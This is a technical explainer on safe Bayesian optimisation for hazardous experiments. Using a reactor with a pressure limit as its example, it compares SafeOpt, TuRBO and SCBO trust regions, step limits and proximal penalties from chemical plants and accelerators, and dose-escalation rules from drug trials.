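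*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) addresses how to estimate the norm from samples. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) builds the safe set from a different kind of uncertainty estimate and proves that each test is safe, again under assumptions and from a starting set that the user knows to be safe. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (September 2026) still describes the theoretical bounds as often conservative and dependent on a norm bound and a correct kernel. It also cites earlier work in which wrongly chosen kernel parameters led to violations.

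The number of settings also limits SafeOpt, because it has to check every combination on a grid to find the expanders and potential maximisers. With 101 levels per setting, three settings give about a million combinations and six give about a trillion. Fiedler and colleagues consider the method impractical beyond about three settings. For larger problems, they propose dropping the search for expanders and running ordinary UCB inside the safe set defined by E and L. This also removes SafeOpt's deliberate tests at the edge of the safe set, although UCB's bonus may still lead to tests there.

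### Methods that learn from failures

Unlike SafeOpt, constrained Bayesian optimisation requires only the final answer to satisfy the constraints and accepts violations during the search. One common approach multiplies expected improvement by the probability that the constraint holds. In the reactor, the model gives a 67% chance that the margin at 120 °C is positive, so this approach would reduce the score there by only a third, whereas SafeOpt excludes that temperature altogether.

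Some of these methods go to the limit on purpose. Tian, Zuniga and colleagues (2024), in *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints*, argue that when physical limits are unknown, the best design usually lies on the boundary between designs that work and designs that fail. They found this in all the real-world benchmark problems they analysed. The lightest aircraft wing, for example, is one that is only just strong enough. Their algorithm, BE-CBO, trains a group of neural networks to estimate the probability C(x) that a design will work, then solves

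maximise EI(x) subject to l(x) ≤ C(x) ≤ u(x)

where EI is expected improvement. The upper limit u keeps the search away from designs that are almost certain to work, and the lower limit l controls how far it may go into the region of likely failure. Without some failures the networks could not locate the boundary, because each experiment tells them only whether the design worked. SafeOpt can avoid this because it measures how large the margin is and can see it shrinking.

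Tian and colleagues say that safe optimisation is less effective at finding the best design because it prioritises avoiding violations. That criticism is fair when a failure ruins only one sample, such as a formulation that does not set or a film with the wrong crystal structure. Fiedler and colleagues likewise say that SafeOpt is the wrong choice if a robot can crash without damage, since a few crashes may be worth the better result. In the reactor, a failed run might mean a discarded batch or a burst vessel, and a pass-or-fail record does not distinguish between them. A chemist could use BE-CBO for constraints on product quality, but the pressure constraint needs a method that does not learn by violating it.

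## Trust regions and limits on step size

A trust region restricts the optimiser to a neighbourhood of the best setting found so far. The model and the exploration bonus stay the same, so 120 °C is as uncertain as before, but the optimiser cannot choose it while it lies outside the region. The method uses no measurement of the hazard, so it is easy to add to an existing search but cannot distinguish a safe direction from a dangerous one.

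Suppose the reactor's best test was at 70 °C and the chemist allows 15 °C on either side, so the trust region runs from 55 to 85 °C. The next test then falls between 77 and 83 °C, whatever the exploration weight. Without the region, any weight above about 1.6 puts the next test at 120 °C.

### How TuRBO moves and resizes the region

The standard algorithm is TuRBO, from Eriksson, Pearce and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization*. They designed it for problems with many settings and thousands of tests, where large parts of the design space always remain uncertain and the usual acquisition functions explore too much. With each setting rescaled to run from 0 to 1, TuRBO works as follows:

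1. The laboratory runs some initial tests spread over the whole design space, and the software fits a Gaussian process to them.
2. The software centres a box on the best setting so far. The box starts with a base side length L of 0.8.
3. It stretches the box along settings with long lengthscales and narrows it along the others, keeping the volume at Lᴰ for D settings. The side for setting i is Lᵢ = L ℓᵢ / (ℓ₁ℓ₂⋯ℓ_D)^(1/D), where ℓᵢ is that setting's lengthscale.
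4. It chooses the next test, or batch of tests, inside the box by Thompson sampling.
5. After three successes in a row, it doubles L, up to a maximum of 1.6. A success is a result better than the best so far.
6. After D failures in a row, if the laboratory runs one test at a time, it halves L.
7. When L falls below 1/128, it discards the region and starts a new one with L at 0.8.

TuRBO can also run several regions at once, each with its own model, and give more tests to the regions that look most promising.

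In a simulated task with 14 settings, two robot hands push objects to a target. TuRBO reached a reward of about 9.4 on this task after 2,000 tests, compared with a reported 8.3 after 30,000 tests for an earlier method designed for large problems. On a test function with 200 settings, Eriksson and colleagues found that the Bayesian methods with a single global model explored too much and made little progress.

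### How much of the edge the region removes

TuRBO's initial region is large. In the reactor, a region with a side of 0.8 centered on 70 °C runs from 30 to 110 °C and excludes only the outer 10 °C at each end. UCB with a weight of 4 would choose 110 °C, the edge of the region, because the bonus is largest there. Thompson sampling weakens this pull toward the edge. *MF-SCBO* (2026), which extends trust-region methods to experiments of differing accuracy, gives this as a reason TuRBO uses Thompson sampling.

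The table shows how often the trust region would still include the limits of a box with three settings if the best setting so far were equally likely to be anywhere in the box and all lengthscales were equal.

| Side length L | Distance from the centre in the reactor | Region reaches at least one limit | Region includes a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 °C | 99% | 51% |
| 0.4 | 20 °C | 78% | 6% |
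| 0.2 | 10 °C | 49% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 5 °C | 27% | 0.1% |

Even at its initial size, the region can include at most one of the eight corners, so the optimiser cannot move from corner to corner as the unrestricted searches did. But it can usually still reach some edge of the search space until the region has shrunk several times. A laboratory that wants to exclude the edges from the start needs a much smaller initial region than the published one.

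Scaling by lengthscale can also widen the region in a dangerous direction, because the lengthscales describe how the yield varies and the hazard may vary differently. Suppose temperature has a lengthscale of 0.2, and the concentration of one reactant has a lengthscale of 0.8 because changing it hardly affects the yield. With L at 0.8, the region extends 20 °C either way in temperature but covers the entire concentration range when centred in the middle of that range. Doubling the concentration still doubles the heat output.

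### Why a trust region does not guarantee safety

A series of successes can move the trust region to the limit. Suppose the chemist had tested only 45 and 70 °C, with the same yields as before, and that the true yield keeps rising with temperature. The region extends 15 °C either way, and the optimiser uses UCB with a weight of 2.

| Test | Region | Temperature chosen | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55–85 °C | 85 °C | 1.2 |
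| 2 | 70–100 °C | 100 °C | 1.5 |
| 3 | 85–115 °C | 115 °C | 1.8 |
| 4 | 100–120 °C | 120 °C | |

The search reaches the limit in four tests. Under TuRBO's rules, the three successes would also have doubled the width of the region by then. With the activation energy of 80 kJ/mol used for the cooling example, each 15 °C step makes the reaction release heat about three times as fast, and at 115 °C it releases heat 26 times as fast as at 70 °C. Success is measured by yield, so a run that gives a good yield but nearly bursts the vessel still counts as a success, and the software centres the next region on it.

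A hazard can also begin between one test and the next. If the mixture started to decompose at 105 °C, the test at 100 °C would look normal and the next one would be 10 °C past the onset. Steps of 5 °C would each raise the heat output by only about 40%, which would give more warning, but only if somebody measured the heat and stopped the search in time.

Restarts are a different danger because they ignore the trust region. In SCBO, a later version of TuRBO for problems with constraints, each new region begins with new tests spread over the whole design space and uses no data from earlier regions. Eriksson and Poloczek (2020), in *Scalable Constrained Bayesian Optimization*, report an average of 42 iterations between restarts on a problem with two settings and 88 on one with five. A laboratory adjusting only a few settings could therefore see a restart within an ordinary experimental budget.

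In the cooling example with three settings, the mixtures that produce more heat than the coolant can remove fill about 1% of the box. A restart with ten initial tests would therefore include such a mixture about one time in ten. The chemist could avoid this by ending the search when the region becomes too small, or by restarting only from settings already known to be safe.

Either change gives up the theoretical guarantee of finding the best setting. Eriksson and Poloczek prove that their algorithm converges to the best setting because it restarts infinitely often and each restart has some chance of testing any given part of the design space. Over an unlimited run, the algorithm is therefore also certain to test any dangerous part of the space, unless an accident ends the search first.

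### Adding constraints to the region

SCBO fits a separate model to each constraint. It centres the trust region on the best setting that satisfied all of them or, if none did, on the setting with the smallest total violation. So once the laboratory has found an acceptable setting, a run that violates the pressure limit cannot become the new centre, however good its yield. To choose a test, SCBO draws a random curve for the objective and one for each constraint. It then picks the candidate with the best drawn objective among those that satisfy every drawn constraint.

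SCBO performed well on problems with many constraints. In a car-design problem with 124 settings and 68 constraints, it found an acceptable design in all 30 runs, while COBYLA, an older trust-region method, did so in 11. In another problem, a controller with 12 settings had to land a simulated spacecraft on each of 50 terrains. SCBO succeeded in 27 of 30 runs, while a method that ranked candidates by expected improvement multiplied by the probability of meeting the constraints succeeded in 8.

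These figures count runs that ended with an acceptable design. The searches could still violate constraints along the way, and each failed landing was a violation. The reactor has a 67% chance of a positive margin at 120 °C, so if that temperature were inside its region, it would count as acceptable in about two out of three random draws.

SCBO can also get stuck near a safety limit. *Local Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2026) explains that, near a curved constraint boundary, candidates that would improve the objective tend to violate the constraints, while those that satisfy the constraints may offer no improvement. SCBO counts both as failures, so the trust region shrinks and may restart. On a truss-design task, the first restart came at about the time progress stalled. In a laboratory, a search close to the limit of safe operation is therefore especially likely to trigger a new round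 of tests over the whole space.

*Feasibility-Driven Trust Region Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses models of both the objective and the constraints to set the trust region's location and size. That could help when acceptable settings are rare, but the models may still be wrong about where those settings are.

### Step limits in chemical plants

Chemical plant operators use real-time optimisation to adjust settings while the plant runs. They usually have a physical model of the process, but it never matches the plant exactly. In *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* (2020), del Rio Chanona, Petsagkourakis and colleagues train Gaussian processes on the differences between model and plant, and restrict each move to a trust region around the current operating point.

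Their rule for resizing the region compares the actual improvement with the predicted one:

ρ = actual reduction in cost / predicted reduction in cost

If ρ is above 0.8 and the move went to the edge of the region, the radius grows by 20%. If ρ is below 0.2, the radius shrinks by 20% and the plant returns to its previous settings. It also returns if the move violated a constraint that the operators have marked as mandatory. A slight improvement far below the prediction counts as a success in TuRBO, but here it counts as a sign that the model is unreliable.

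del Rio Chanona and colleagues tested the method on a simulated reactor with a temperature range of 70 to 100 °C, an adjustable feed rate and limits on two substances in the output. In 30 runs with different measurement noise, the search came close to the best settings within 7 to 11 moves, but it violated the constraints several times on the way. The plant detects a violation only by making the move, so returning to the previous settings limits how long the violation lasts but does not prevent it.

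The physical model made the search more reliable. On a simulated bioreactor with 12 settings, all eight runs with an approximate model came close to the best result within 25 to 40 batches. Without the model, some runs were still far from the best result after 50. A chemist with even a rough heat balance could use it in the same way to predict the safety margin.

The exploration bonus helped inside the trust region. On a smaller test problem with noisy measurements, some runs without a bonus got stuck at poor settings, while runs with one usually reached the best setting. del Rio Chanona and colleagues suggest that adding a multiple of the standard deviation to each predicted constraint value could prevent violations. SafeOpt uses the same pessimistic approach. *Safe Real-Time Optimization using Multi-Fidelity Gaussian Processes* (2021) combines a trust region with chance constraints, which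 must hold with a specified probability.

### Penalties on large moves in particle accelerators

Accelerator operators have practical reasons to avoid large moves. Changing a magnet's setting takes time, and a sudden change can make the beam unstable. One solution is proximal biasing, which multiplies the acquisition score by a weight that falls with distance from the last test. *Turn-Key Constrained Parameter Space Exploration for Particle Accelerators Using Bayesian Active Learning* (2021) includes such a term in its method for exploring an accelerator's settings. A typical weight is

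w(x) = exp(−(x − x₀)² / 2p²)

where x₀ is the last test and p sets how quickly the weight falls.

The penalty makes large moves less likely but does not rule them out. Suppose the reactor's last test was at 70 °C and p is 50 °C. At an exploration weight of 2, the penalty lowers the score at 120 °C from 1.70 to 1.03, and the optimiser chooses about 80 °C, which scores 1.42. At a weight of 4, 120 °C still scores 2.08 after the penalty, compared with 1.85 for the best interior setting, so the optimiser jumps to the limit. The method also works only with positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a small weight raises it.

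*Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Accelerator Tuning* (2020) found that the penalty shortened the average move. The optimiser can still jump to a distant, uncertain region when the score is high enough, which the paper presents as an advantage over lowering the exploration weight. For a hazardous reactor this is a weakness, since the remaining large jumps are those with the largest bonuses. *Bayesian Optimization Algorithms for Accelerator Physics* (2023) notes that sensitive systems sometimes need a hard limit on the distance moved, although this restricts the exploration needed to find the best setting.

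A proximal penalty also differs from a trust region because it is centred on the last test. TuRBO returns to the best setting after a failure, but under a proximal penalty a series of small moves can drift towards a limit even if none of them improves the result.

At SuperKEKB, a particle collider in Japan, the tuning software changes parameters in small increments, so reaching a distant proposal takes many steps. *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses proximal biasing to save time on these moves, but warns that the biasing can make the optimisation less effective. Moving in increments also has a safety benefit if an interlock can stop the move partway.

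The work that most closely combines a step limit with safe exploration is *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* by Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022). They tested a step-limited version of safe Bayesian optimisation on an X-ray laser and a proton accelerator in Switzerland, with up to 16 parameters and 224 constraints. Standard SafeOpt can handle only about three parameters. They call the results promising.

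### Expanding only where uncertainty is low

Adaptive expansion, the method of Chen and Fuge for searches without fixed limits, maximises expected improvement, but only over settings that satisfy

σ²(x) ≤ τ k₀

where k₀ is the prior variance and τ is a number between 0 and 1. High uncertainty can therefore exclude a setting as well as raise its score. With τ at 0.5, the reactor's search region runs from 27 to 113 °C.

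The region grows with every test, whatever the result. A test at 113 °C would bring 120 °C into the region even if the vessel nearly burst. SafeOpt would stop expanding the region if the safety margin at 113 °C were small.

Chen and Fuge adjust τ during the search to prevent over-exploration. While nearby settings might still noticeably improve on the best result, they lower τ until the expected improvement is smaller at the edge of the region than near the best setting. They require more local refinement as the budget runs out. They also describe a version for constrained problems, which requires each test to have at least a 50% chance of being feasible. That threshold is reasonable when failure means a program crash, but it would allow the reactor to run at 120 °C.

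### The rule against skipping doses

First-in-human drug trials have long limited how far the dose can rise in one step. Doctors choose a set of increasing doses in advance. In the continual reassessment method, a trial design from 1990, a statistical model estimates the risk of serious side effects at each dose, and the next patients receive the dose whose estimated risk is closest to a target. The original design could move up several doses after only a few patients had tolerated the drug. Critics feared that it would expose too many patients to overdoses, so later versions start at the lowest dose and do not skip untested doses on the way up.

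The design has no exploration bonus, so the concern was about predictions based on very little data. The rule would limit the effect of a bonus just as well, because it restricts upward moves whatever the reason for them. It also has two safety advantages over TuRBO: dose increases depend on side effects rather than on how well the drug works, and doctors can reduce the dose by any number of levels at once.

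A rule against skipping doses protects less when the doses are far apart. In the reactor, the rule would allow a step from 95 °C to 120 °C if the temperature levels were 25 °C apart, but only to 100 °C if they were 5 °C apart. The protection also depends on the side effects of one dose appearing before anyone receives the next, which is a problem for drugs whose toxicity develops slowly.

### Does staying local explain good results?

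TuRBO's success suggested that optimisers with many settings need an explicit restriction to a local region. *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (2024) challenged this by reporting that standard Bayesian optimisation could outperform the best existing methods without one. Its main change was to assume lengthscales that grow with the square root of the number of settings, as the typical distance between random points does. Each test then reduces uncertainty over a wider area, which shrinks the uncertainty bonus for distant points. *Standard Gaussian Process is All You Need for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2024) independently reported good results from a standard model that starts with long lengthscales. *BO-Arena* (2026) describes this success as striking because the algorithm is almost the same as the one the field began with.

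*Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* argues that these standard methods succeed partly because they search locally anyway. The software starts its search for the highest acquisition score partly from copies of the best earlier tests, with about 20 settings changed on average. On four realistic problems with 124 to 6,392 settings, the method with scaled lengthscales explored least of those compared, measured by the length of a round trip through its tests. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* adds that its spherical linear model searches about as locally as standard models do, while the ordinary linear model jumps between distant corners.

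Locality does not help on every problem. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* compared TuRBO with the scaled-lengthscale method and an evolutionary algorithm on three test functions with 100 settings. TuRBO came first on one function, second on another and last on the third. A trust region can be a disadvantage in small, smooth problems. Eriksson and Poloczek found that expected improvement worked best without a trust region on a problem with two settings and two easy constraints. Many laboratory searches have only a few settings, so results from high-dimensional problems are weak evidence about them.

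A local search can also take place at the boundary. In the car-design problem, the best designs that the scaled-lengthscale method found usually had about 93 of the 124 settings at a limit, and its tests placed more settings at their limits as the search went on. Changing these settings had little effect on the result. The round-trip measure cannot detect that a search is at the boundary, because tests close together there give the same length as tests equally close together in the interior.

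A trust region can prevent early jumps to distant edges, but it cannot keep the search away from an edge where results are good. For a laboratory with many settings, a standard optimiser with longer lengthscales may be about as efficient. But that optimiser's short steps depend on the fitted model and on how the software searches for the highest score. Only an explicit limit guarantees that the next experiment will be close to conditions the laboratory has already tried.
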